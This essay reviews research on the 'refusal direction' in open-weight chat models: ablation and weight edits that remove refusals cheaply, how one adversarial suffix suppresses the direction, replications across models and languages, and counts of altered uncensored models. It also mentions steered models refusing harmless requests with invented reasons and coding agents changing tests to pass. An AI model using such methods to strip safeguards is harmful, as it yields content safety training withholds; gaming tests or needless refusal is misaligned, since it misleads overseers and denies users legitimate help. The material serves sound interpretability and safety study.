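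Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark whose ten categories include fraud, malware, physical harm and disinformation. They generated replies of up to 512 tokens with and without ablation and gave each reply two scores.

The refusal score is 1 if the reply contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and 0 otherwise. This score is quick to compute but crude, since a model can refuse without using a stock phrase, and a reply of gibberish counts as not refusing. The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to classify content, labels the reply safe, and 0 if unsafe.

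The two scores are more informative together. If ablation had only made the models produce gibberish, the refusal score would have fallen but the safety score would have stayed high, because gibberish is harmless. If the models had apologised and then complied, only the safety score would have fallen.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the requests. With the direction ablated, both scores fell sharply in all 13 models, regardless of size or kind of safety training, so the models were mostly producing the harmful content they had been trained to withhold.

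To test the opposite effect, the researchers added the vector at a single layer while the models answered 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. The models normally answered almost all of these, but they refused most of them with the vector added. Some refusals gave invented reasons. In an example from the April preview, Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning because the subject "can be used for malicious purposes". Asked why gamification matters in education, it replied that gamification is addictive and should not be used there. As in the pie experiment, the responses stayed on the topic of the request but treated it as dangerous.

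### In what sense is the direction necessary and sufficient?

The ablation test is evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal, and the addition test is evidence that it is sufficient, though both terms have narrower meanings here than in logic.

"Necessary" means that removing only the direction stops the model from refusing most requests it would otherwise refuse. The claim is about averages over test prompts, so it doesn't rule out refusals that arise in some other way. The Llama 2 results below include many such refusals.

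"Sufficient" means that adding the vector at about the strength it has on harmful prompts makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. The vector is sufficient only inside a working chat model, because the later layers still have to turn it into words.

Other directions could also pass both tests, especially ones that overlap with the one the study found, and later researchers disagree about how many there are. The tests also don't show that the model uses the study's direction only for refusal.

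Even so, passing both tests is much stronger evidence than a probe result, and the six heads from the earlier experiments passed only one.

In the April preview, the researchers applied principal component analysis to activations from harmful and harmless prompts. They found that the first component alone separated the two groups in the middle and later layers, and that beyond a certain layer it was the same as the difference in means. The preview calls this strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because when a dataset consists of two groups that lie far apart, the direction of greatest variation will usually be the line between them, whatever the groups are. The plots show that the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they give little evidence about what makes it refuse.

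### The Llama 2 anomaly

A permanent change to a model's weights can have the same effect as ablating the direction while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues tested models edited this way on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another benchmark, and used a classifier to determine whether the model carried out each one. HarmBench specifies each model's default system prompt, but the researchers also ran the test without one. The table gives the share of requests that the edited models carried out.

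| Edited model | Default system prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

On the Qwen models, the edit worked about as well as the best attacks that search for a separate text string for each request, and the system prompt made little difference. On Llama 2 7B, the default system prompt cut the edit's success rate from 79.9% to 22.6%, and the drop was proportionally larger for the two bigger Llama 2 models.

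Llama 2's default system prompt is a long paragraph of instructions to be safe and avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the edit disables a model's built-in tendency to refuse but not its ability to follow instructions, including instructions to avoid harm. Llama 2 may also have learned to give system prompts more weight than Qwen does, and the figures in the table can't separate the effect of the prompt's wording from that of the model's training.

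The right-hand column better shows how well safety training protects an open-weight model, because someone who can edit the model's weights can also delete its system prompt. The left-hand column is more relevant to whether refusal always depends on the direction. With explicit instructions in the system prompt, the edited Llama 2 models failed to carry out more than three quarters of the requests, even though they could no longer write to the direction. If the researchers' explanation is right, these models can refuse in at least two ways, only one of which uses the direction.

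### Side effects

To check whether ablation stopped refusals by making the models worse at everything, Arditi and colleagues compared the original and edited models on four standard tests: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
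|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The changes on the first three tests are small and go in both directions, as they would if they were mostly noise. Of the 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had any score outside the 99% confidence interval around the original model's performance.

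Unlike on the other tests, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell for every model. The drops are small, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance. The researchers note that the test includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. Earlier work that used fine-tuning to remove safety training also found lower TruthfulQA scores. The direction therefore seems to affect some answers that aren't refusals, perhaps by making a model more cautious about dubious claims.

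These tests are mostly questions with short, checkable answers, so they would miss damage to long conversations or to a model's judgement about borderline requests. The selection rules also made a finding of little damage more likely, because they had already excluded any direction whose removal noticeably changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

Subtracting the vector at one layer also stopped refusals, but it raised the models' prediction error on ordinary text more than ablation did. Subtraction shifts the activations for every prompt by the same amount, so it moves harmful prompts towards the region where harmless ones lie, but also pushes harmless prompts out of that region to where the model's activations rarely go. Ablation usually moves harmless prompts less.

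### How one adversarial suffix works

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, often meaningless to a human reader, that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Attackers find these strings by automated search. If refusal depends on one direction, a successful suffix might work by suppressing that direction.

Arditi and colleagues checked this for one suffix on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model they studied. They collected 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused but answered when the suffix was present. They ran each request alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. Each time, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token.

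The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high with the random string. The adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests at every layer where it had been high.

To find the cause, the researchers examined the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction at the last token. Without a suffix, these heads attend mainly to the instruction. When the suffix was present, they shifted their attention to it and wrote much less along the refusal direction. The random string did not have this effect. The suffix therefore seems to work by diverting the attention of heads that would otherwise pass on the information that the request is harmful.

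This is useful support for the main result because the search that produced the suffix didn't use the refusal direction. It selected text only for making the model comply, and that text lowered the component along the direction the researchers had identified by other means. But they tested only one suffix on one small model, and other suffixes could work differently. They also chose requests on which the attack succeeded, so the analysis doesn't explain why it fails on others.

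### Where the direction comes from

A base model has been trained only to predict text, not yet to act as a chat assistant. Arditi and colleagues tested whether the directions they had found in chat models were also present in the corresponding base models. The base models' activations had a higher component along these directions for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, although the models had never had safety training.

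Safety training therefore seems more likely to teach the model to refuse when an existing signal is strong than to create the direction from scratch. The group had suggested something similar in April, when they wrote that fine-tuning tends to adjust mechanisms a model already has, so there may be no separate refusal circuit to find. They offered this to explain why they had learned so little from searching for one. It would also help explain why such a simple method works on so many models, since base models trained on similar text might learn similar distinctions.

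The name "refusal direction" is also questionable. The direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones even in a model that was never trained to refuse, so it is very unlikely to have started out as a representation of refusal.

### The limits that the researchers set out

Arditi and colleagues tested open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters and warned that the result may not hold for larger models, proprietary models, or models trained in new ways. The caveat about training has become more important since 2024 because developers have introduced new methods, such as the one OpenAI used for GPT-5.

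They also say that their method for finding the direction is probably not the best. It relies on rules of thumb, such as the cut-off of 0.1 for side effects and the exclusion of late layers. They describe the paper as an "existence proof" that such a direction can be found, rather than a careful study of how best to find it. Finding one suitable direction in each model is enough for that purpose, but it leaves open whether a better method would find a cleaner direction, or several.

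The researchers used several measures of a chat model's coherence because they consider every available one flawed. They don't claim to fully explain how adversarial suffixes work. When they published, it was also largely unknown how a model computes the refusal direction from the text of a request and how later layers turn it into a written refusal.

Finally, the researchers make no claim about what the direction means. They call it the "refusal direction" because of how the model behaves when they add or remove it. They write that it might represent harm or danger, or something with no straightforward interpretation.

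## Why was the result so cheap to repeat?

Arditi and colleagues estimate that using their method to remove refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in compute. Discovering the method took far more work, because the group spent months studying attention heads and looking for a circuit before it settled on a direction. Anyone who starts from the finished method can skip that work. The low computing cost was only one of several things that made the result easy to copy.

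### What a copy requires

Finding a refusal direction takes only averages and a subtraction, with no gradient training. This saves little computing, since Arditi and colleagues also removed refusals from Llama 3 8B by fine-tuning, and the training took about ten minutes on one GPU. Preparing the fine-tuning data was more work. They had another model write five answers to each harmful request, then discarded the refusals and harmless answers, which left 243 usable pairs. Finding the direction requires only the requests, so nobody has to produce or collect harmful answers.

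Computing a refusal direction doesn't take many prompts either. The original study used a total of 320 for each direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed their directions from 32 prompts of each kind, as the public version of the original code does.

The researchers released that code, and their April 2024 preview linked to a notebook that demonstrates the method in a web browser. *Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat*, a write-up on a personal website, started from that notebook.

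The models were also free to download, and many fit on modest hardware. Parameters usually take up two bytes each, so a 14-billion-parameter model needs 28 GB of memory and fits on one of the 48 GB GPUs that Arditi and colleagues used. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB, and they spread the larger models over four of these GPUs. Leung (2026), who describes himself as new to interpretability, repeated the experiment in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?* using Qwen2.5-1.5B, which he chose to fit on a single 8 GB GPU.

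Refusal is also close to a yes-or-no behaviour, which makes it easy to score. In four of the five model families, Arditi and colleagues could estimate how likely a model was to refuse from the probability of a single opening token. Such simple scoring could mislead if an edit just stopped the model from printing the phrases that count as refusals. To check this, they asked an edited Llama 3 8B to repeat one of its old refusals word for word, and it did, which showed that the edit had not simply blocked the words.

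Finally, the effect is large enough to see without statistics. Leung measured how often Qwen2.5-1.5B refused, using new prompts and comparing the refusal direction with a random vector of the same length:

| Test | No intervention | Refusal direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, direction ablated | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmless prompts, vector added | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

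When he repeated the test with a fresh sample of prompts, ablation lowered refusals of harmful prompts to 0.12 and addition raised refusals of harmless ones to 0.94. A couple of dozen prompts would be enough to notice changes this large. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take about 1,500 prompts in each condition.

The test depends on the model refusing enough harmful prompts to begin with. Leung first tried Gemma 3 1B, which refused only about 40% of them. He had decided in advance that a rate below 50% would leave too little refusal to remove, so he recorded that the model could not be tested and moved on to another. He drew no conclusion about whether Gemma has a refusal direction.

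Needing little compute is probably not what set the refusal result apart, since Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition needed about as little. But that method's refusal vector hardly changed what the smaller Llama 2 model wrote, while the 2024 study produced a large change in a behaviour that anyone could recognise.

### Counting the model runs

Computing the 160 candidate vectors for Llama 3 8B (32 layers times five template tokens) takes only 256 runs of the model, one for each training prompt, because each run produces the activations at every layer and token.

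Most of the cost comes from choosing among the candidates. Each of the three selection scores takes 32 runs per candidate, which makes 96.

| Step | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Compute the candidates from 256 training prompts | 256 |
| Ablate each candidate on 32 harmful prompts | 5,120 |
| Add each candidate on 32 harmless prompts | 5,120 |
| Ablate each candidate on 32 harmless prompts | 5,120 |
| Run the harmless prompts unchanged, for comparison | 32 |
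| Total | 15,648 |

The rules exclude the last fifth of the layers anyway, so skipping them from the start would leave 130 candidates and reduce the total to 12,768.

These runs are short because the model doesn't write a reply. Arditi and colleagues report that computing and choosing a direction took about five minutes for models of up to 14 billion parameters. For Llama 3 8B, that works out to roughly 50 runs per second, which is plausible because a GPU can process many prompts at once. The larger models took about an hour on four GPUs, or four GPU-hours, which costs less than $5 if a GPU rents for less than $1.25 an hour.

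Judging the candidates by their full replies would have been much slower. Testing ablation on harmful prompts and addition on harmless ones would require 64 replies per candidate, or 10,240 in total. A model runs once for every token it writes, so with replies of up to 512 tokens, the search could take 5.2 million runs. The speed of the search therefore depends on refusals having predictable openings. A researcher looking for a direction for flattery or deception could compute the candidates just as quickly, but would probably need more computation to choose among them.

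### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Other interpretability methods need more preparation. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features, called latents. Researchers normally train one for each layer they want to study, and they need new ones for a new model.

Joad and colleagues used both approaches, so their study allows a direct comparison. They computed refusal directions for three chat models but could study latents in only two, because they found no public autoencoder for Qwen 7B Chat. They used autoencoders at layers 9, 20 and 31 for Gemma 2 9B and at one late layer for Llama. The Llama autoencoder may not match the steered model exactly, since the paper lists the model as Llama 3 and the autoencoder as one for Llama 3.1.

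Using an autoencoder that someone has already released can take little compute. Joad and colleagues found latents related to refusal by counting how often each latent was active on harmful prompts that the model refused and on harmless prompts that it answered. Training the autoencoder takes the most compute, and someone has to repeat it for each new model and layer.

Circuit analysis takes more work for each result. One recent form produces an attribution graph, a map of how features influenced one another while the model produced a particular output. According to *On Learning Mechanistic Interpretability*, a learner's account of the field, the method that Anthropic published in 2025 succeeds on only about 25% of the prompts researchers try. A successful graph describes one prompt and doesn't show whether the same circuit handles others. A refusal direction, by contrast, is an average over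 many prompts, and researchers can test it on new ones in minutes.

### Do-able problems and bandwagons

Cheap, standardised methods have helped to spread a line of research before. In the 1980s, many American cancer laboratories began to study oncogenes, genes that can turn a normal cell into a cancer cell. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura attributes the shift to a package that combined a theory offering a single explanation for many kinds of cancer with new methods for isolating, copying and reading DNA. She calls the shift a bandwagon because large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations committed their resources to one approach. The US National Institutes of Health funded 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987, and its spending on them rose from $5.5 million to $103.2 million.

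Standard tools made it easier for researchers to join in. Separating pieces of DNA by size took exceptional manual skill until companies sold equipment that made it routine. By the early 1980s, researchers could follow recipes from a laboratory manual and order enzymes by post. One oncogene group received so many requests for its DNA probes that a technician worked full-time making and sending them, and the group eventually gave its stocks to a non-profit supplier.

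Fujimura, who had written about "do-able" problems in a 1987 paper, argues that oncogene researchers won allies by offering such problems. Available techniques could answer them, laboratories already had the equipment or could get it fairly easily, and the answers would satisfy an important audience.

Refusal directions fit this description well. The experiment takes minutes, many machine learning groups already have suitable GPUs, and both safety researchers and people who want unrestricted models care about the outcome. The public notebook does much the same job as the laboratory manual. The selection rules use fixed thresholds instead of a researcher's judgement to choose the layer and token, much as the DNA equipment replaced manual skill. The methods also come with a theory, the linear representation hypothesis, which gives researchers a reason to look for a direction and a way to interpret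 the one they find.

The comparison works less well for commitment, which is central to Fujimura's definition. Cancer laboratories had to retrain staff, buy supplies and win grants, which gave them reasons to continue the work. Someone who computes a refusal direction over a weekend has invested little and can easily move on to something else, so thousands of people could do it without creating a bandwagon in her sense. Oncogene researchers also made a broader claim. They said they had found a common explanation for findings across cancer research, while Arditi and colleagues made a claim about one behaviour and described their paper as an existence proof.

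Fujimura also had better evidence about motives, because she interviewed scientists and observed them at work. She concluded that by 1984 people were joining the bandwagon mainly because it was a bandwagon. The tools for steering show that the experiment was easy to copy, but not whether people copied it out of curiosity, for their careers or because others were doing it. Fujimura says it is an open empirical question whether packages of theory and methods matter as much in other bandwagons.

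### Use in teaching

An experiment that takes minutes and gives an obvious result is useful for teaching. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Neel Nanda (2025), who supervised the refusal study, advises newcomers to spend no more than a month on the basics and then try small projects of one to five days. The refusal paper is his first example of a study to replicate and extend. He notes that applying the method to a new model is easy because the data can be reused, while applying it to a new concept is harder. He also suggests a steering exercise in which learners have a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then use the difference in means to make GPT-2 Small sound happier.

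Nanda co-wrote the paper he is recommending, and he acknowledges that many of the guide's links are to his own work. His list of core techniques includes activation patching, linear probes and the use of sparse autoencoders, but he lists steering vectors as optional.

Other courses give the refusal result less attention. MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, lists the paper under further reading. ARENA, a training programme that publishes its coding exercises, teaches related methods with other examples. *New ARENA material* (2026) announces eight sets of exercises, each taking a day or two. In one set, learners steer a model along an "assistant axis", a direction that separates assistant-like characters from more fantastical ones, and then build vectors for particular character traits. In another, they work out why a steering experiment fails. None of the eight is devoted to refusal, so the wider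 family of methods seems better established in teaching than the refusal experiment.

AI coding tools have made these exercises even quicker. ARENA used to tell learners to write the code without these tools, but in its 2026 announcement it leans towards recommending that more of them use language models to get through the material faster. ARENA also warns that a coding agent that keeps revising its work may change the tests to make them pass. Checking the code becomes a larger part of the work as writing it gets faster.

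### Easy questions and early errors

Methods that take little effort can draw people towards easy questions. A senior cancer researcher complained to Fujimura that a new assistant professor, who needs preliminary data to win a grant, avoids difficult fundamental problems and instead adds a small piece of bandwagon research to a "well-plowed field". Applicants to AI safety research programmes may face similar pressure. Nanda says that many applicants to his stream who are new to the field spend a weekend on a small project.

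The risk is that researchers keep finding refusal directions in new models because the prompts and code are ready, while harder behaviours get less attention. Deception, for example, is harder to detect because it has no stock opening phrase, unlike refusal. A large effect can also make a project look more informative than it is. Nanda distinguishes understanding a model from using its internals to control it, and notes that steering has to compete with prompting and fine-tuning as a way to control models.

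But ease of repetition can't be the whole problem, since resource-intensive methods attract routine work too. Nanda describes small refinements to sparse autoencoders as a recent fad, and includes some of his own papers in the criticism.

The main argument for quick tests is that they expose errors sooner. Leung's control, for example, took only another set of runs. If ablating a random direction had also stopped refusals, his result would not have been evidence about the refusal direction. He could also set his criteria in advance and report a model that failed them, because he had put so little work into that model. A group that had spent months training an autoencoder would probably find it harder to abandon.

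Joad and colleagues used this low-compute method to find a problem with the original account. They computed directions for 11 kinds of prompt, including incomplete questions and requests for things a language model can't do. When they ablated a direction derived from safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. The original study couldn't have found this because the only requests in it that models were expected to refuse were harmful.

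This example supports the case for tests that take little effort, but only when people change something. The difference in means gives one direction for each layer and token, however many directions affect refusal, so repeating the recipe on similar prompts would mostly miss the same things. Joad and colleagues found the gap by changing the prompts, which took very little work. To study what the different kinds of refusal had in common inside the model, they used sparse autoencoders, but they had none for one of their three models.

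## Who repeated it, and what did the repetitions add?

Researchers can follow up on the 2024 refusal result in three ways. They can replicate it directly by running the same test again, or extend it by changing one condition, such as the language, to see whether it still holds. They can also reuse it by assuming it is correct and building on it, but this seldom shows whether the original claim was right.

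### New models

In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) ran the original procedure on eight chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including newer ones such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They wanted to improve the step that chooses among candidate directions. The original procedure uses the first token of a response to estimate whether the model is refusing, so it can mistake an answer beginning "I can do that!" for a refusal, or a refusal beginning "Here's why I cannot help" for an answer.

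Siu and colleagues replace the original selection procedure with one that uses only activations. They ablate each candidate direction on harmful prompts and measure the cosine similarity between the resulting activations and unmodified activations from harmless prompts. They also add the direction on harmless prompts and compare the result with unmodified activations from harmful prompts. They choose the direction with the highest total similarity. On 512 harmful and 512 harmless test prompts, directions chosen this way generally worked about as well as those from the original procedure. That procedure found no usable direction in Gemma 2 27B.

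Their method doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it also works on a model that refuses everything. To test this, they used a system prompt to make six models refuse every validation prompt, chose directions while it was in place, and then tested those directions without it. Removing them worked almost exactly as well as removing directions chosen without the system prompt. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply after ordinary ablation and after an alternative that sets the component along the direction to its average for harmless prompts at one layer.

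| Model | Ordinary ablation | Reset to harmless average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 53% |

Neither kind of removal is better on every model. A model that keeps refusing after ordinary ablation may still have a refusal direction that a different intervention can use. The number of directions that must be removed may also vary by model. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) reports that removing one was enough on Gemma, but more had to be removed on Qwen and Llama when the ablation covered only a narrow band of layers.

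### New languages

Developers do much of their safety training in English, so a refusal direction might depend on English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this by machine-translating the original study's prompts into 13 other languages. They computed a direction from the English prompts, ablated it, and gave the models 572 harmful requests in each language. They translated the replies back into English and used a classifier to check for compliance.

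Ablating the English direction increased compliance in every language. Ablating directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also raised compliance, to around 90% or more in every language in which the models normally refused. The direction is therefore unlikely to control only English refusal phrases, since refusals in other languages open with different tokens.

Yoruba was the exception. Llama 3.1 8B already complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English, so there was little refusal to remove. Refusals were also harder to induce in Yoruba. Adding the English vector to Gemma 2 9B cut compliance to zero in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

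Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to refusal directions being nearly parallel across languages. They argue that models are easier to manipulate in languages other than English because harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated in those languages. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 for two well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Separation can't be the whole explanation, because German had the lowest score of the three, yet the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German.

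The non-English directions in their main experiments all came from languages in which the models usually refuse harmful requests. Ivanova (2026), also at LMU Munich, tested what happens when a model doesn't usually refuse in a language. For *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, she adapted the earlier code for Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. She tested one model, Qwen2.5 14B, which normally complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

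A high starting rate leaves little room for an increase, so Ivanova calculated how much of the available room each ablation used:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Ablating the English direction, for example, raised compliance in Belarusian from about 0.25 to 0.99, so Δ = 0.74/0.75, or about 0.99. A Δ of zero means compliance did not change, and a negative Δ means it fell.

The English and Belarusian directions transferred well to most languages. The Bashkir direction barely affected English, where compliance reached only 6%, and ablating it lowered compliance in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't reliably affect refusal in any language.

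Her figures support this better for Bashkir than for Tajik. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, a Δ of about 0.63 by her measure. Δ is also unstable for Tajik requests, because compliance starts at 92% and a change of one percentage point moves Δ by 0.125. Still, the results suggest that "universal" is too strong, and that a direction transfers best when it comes from a language in which the model refuses fairly reliably.

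Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) already take the transfer between languages as their starting point in *Minionese* and say they aren't trying to establish it again. Their benchmark has 385 harmful requests and 385 harmless counterparts, each translated or altered in four ways across 18 languages, or 55,440 prompts in total. In several languages with less training data, a probe could detect from the activations that a request was harmful, but the model often complied anyway. They think the activations had too small a component along the English refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

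If this explanation is right, the English direction should also control refusal in those languages. Ivanova's results give mixed support for this. Ablating that direction raised compliance in Bashkir and Tajik to nearly 100%, but adding it lowered compliance only to 41% and 43%.

### Other behaviours

Researchers have also applied the method to other behaviours. For example, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) computes a direction for political censorship from 24 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 24 control prompts.

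In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character. They had three models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged the activations over each role's replies. The assistant axis is the average activation for the default character minus the average for the roles. Adding this direction to the models' activations made them more resistant to prompts that tell them to play a character willing to give harmful answers.

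They also tried a gentler intervention that sets a minimum for the component along the axis:

x′ = x − v·min(vᵀx − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis as a unit vector and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and an activation has a component of 3, the formula adds 2v and brings the component up to 5. If the component is already 7, nothing changes. Unlike ordinary activation addition, the formula doesn't change a model's activations while it is behaving normally.

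In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the minimum reduced harmful replies to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the layers and the value of τ using the same prompts and benchmarks, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

Lu and colleagues needed 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, to describe 70% of the variation between roles, and they don't claim that one direction accounts for a model's character. Position on the axis also leaves out important differences. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

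A stronger claim about a single direction has held up less well. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, behaves badly on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different harmful datasets developed very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues checked this with a wider range of data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). The table gives the average similarity between a model's direction after training on bad medical advice and the same model's direction after training on something else.

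| Other training data | Model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.77 |
| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice rewritten as code | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.46 |
| Insecure code | Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.04 |

The third row is the most informative because its two datasets have the same content in different formats. The similarity of only 0.46 suggests that the direction partly reflects format. The earlier study may therefore have found high similarities because all its datasets consisted of advice.

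An intervention by Li, Dai and colleagues also gave evidence against a shared direction. When they ablated the direction from the model trained on insecure code in the model trained on medical advice, misalignment increased. Ablating the second model's own direction reduced it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes a direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned replies, and likewise warns that the direction may capture differences in content or style.

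In speech recognition, a simple difference in means had almost no effect. Herron, Colagrande and colleagues (2026), in *How to Get the Best and Fairest Performance*, tried to reduce transcription errors, including for groups of speakers whom the models transcribe less accurately. They subtracted the average activation for a target group from the average for standard speakers, then added the difference to the activations of three models as they transcribed speech. On a dataset of voice commands, this lowered the average character error rate by at most 0.07 percentage points, even with the best layer and strength chosen in hindsight. When they instead trained vectors to reduce errors, the rate for one model, HuBERT, fell from 5.84% to as low as 3.50%.

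Subtracting means had worked for earlier researchers when both groups of speakers read the same text. Herron and colleagues dropped this requirement because few collections of recordings meet it, and they think dropping it made the method fail. A difference in means includes every systematic difference between two sets of examples, whether in wording, format or the behaviour of interest. The method is easy to apply to a new subject, but it may be hard to find two sets that differ only in the behaviour of interest.

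### The direction as a measuring instrument

Two papers from November 2026 use a refusal direction to study why changing the form of a request makes a model less likely to refuse.

One repetition concerns multiple-choice questions, which are common in safety tests although models rarely refuse them. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without answer options. They computed a refusal direction from a separate set of prompts and checked that adding and removing it had the expected effects.

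On questions that Llama usually refused when they came without options, its activations had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. When the same questions came with options, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The effect was much weaker in Qwen, and there were few refused questions to measure.

A lower cosine similarity doesn't necessarily mean a weaker refusal signal, because the similarity would also fall if the multiple-choice format made activations longer in other directions. Epifantsev and colleagues also disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing an answer letter in Llama, and the probability of a refusal opening rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads had little effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to interfere with refusal, although the model still strongly preferred to answer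 even with those heads disabled.

The other paper, *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026), compares a harmful statement, the same claim phrased as a question, and the question followed by "Yes". The affirmed question endorses the claim as the statement does, but the model studied, Qwen3.5-VL-27B, refused 29.6% of statements and 19.4% of affirmed questions. It refused 8.3% of questions without the "Yes".

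Readings along the refusal direction followed a pattern similar to that of the refusal rate. Turning the statement into a question lowered the reading in 99 of 105 further samples. Adding "Yes" recovered 63% of the drop, compared with about half for the refusal rate.

Xu and colleagues then intervened in 13 cases in which the model refused the statement but neither of the other versions. They took the part of the activation difference associated with the change to a question and added it back to the activations for the affirmed question. This restored refusal in 11 cases, but in only one when they first removed the part along the refusal direction. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the cases because they showed the effect. Still, the intervention is stronger evidence than the readings alone because it links the direction to what the model did.

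Both groups computed their directions by comparing prompts the model had refused with prompts it hadn't, whereas Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. Comparing by refusal should make the directions measure refusal more directly, though researchers still disagree about what such a direction represents.

### How much of this work tests the original claim?

Paper Digest, a service that ranks research papers, placed Arditi and colleagues' refusal paper 15th on its March 2026 list of the most influential papers from NeurIPS 2024. The ranking doesn't distinguish papers that test the result from papers that rely on it.

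Siu et al. and Leung tested the claim directly on new models. Wang et al. and Ivanova extended it to new languages, and Joad et al. extended it to new kinds of refusal. Ifebi et al., Epifantsev et al. and Xu et al. instead used a refusal direction to study something else. The work on assistant characters, emergent misalignment and speech shows where the method is useful, but it can't confirm or refute a claim about refusal.

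These examples aren't a random sample, so they don't show what proportion of papers test the claim. But Lee and colleagues' survey suggests that untested assumptions are common in this area.

Even the test prompts overlap. Wang and colleagues translated the original study's prompts, and Siu and colleagues drew theirs from many of the same public collections. If those prompts made refusal look simpler than it is, both studies would probably have repeated the error. Their agreement is good evidence that the method works on many models, but weaker evidence that it works on every kind of request.

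### Altered models outside research

People outside research use the method to make models that don't refuse. In May 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models altered this way, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a broader count that includes fine-tuning and other ways of removing safety training. It identifies 12,360 repositories published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026:

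| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Models merged from several others | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safety training | 178 |

About two thirds of the repositories are copies, so the total greatly overstates the number of distinct altered models. A language model sorted the repositories into these categories, so the counts are approximate. At least 1,055 accounts produced original altered models, and 61% of them published only one. Neither source includes a count of the people who use the models.

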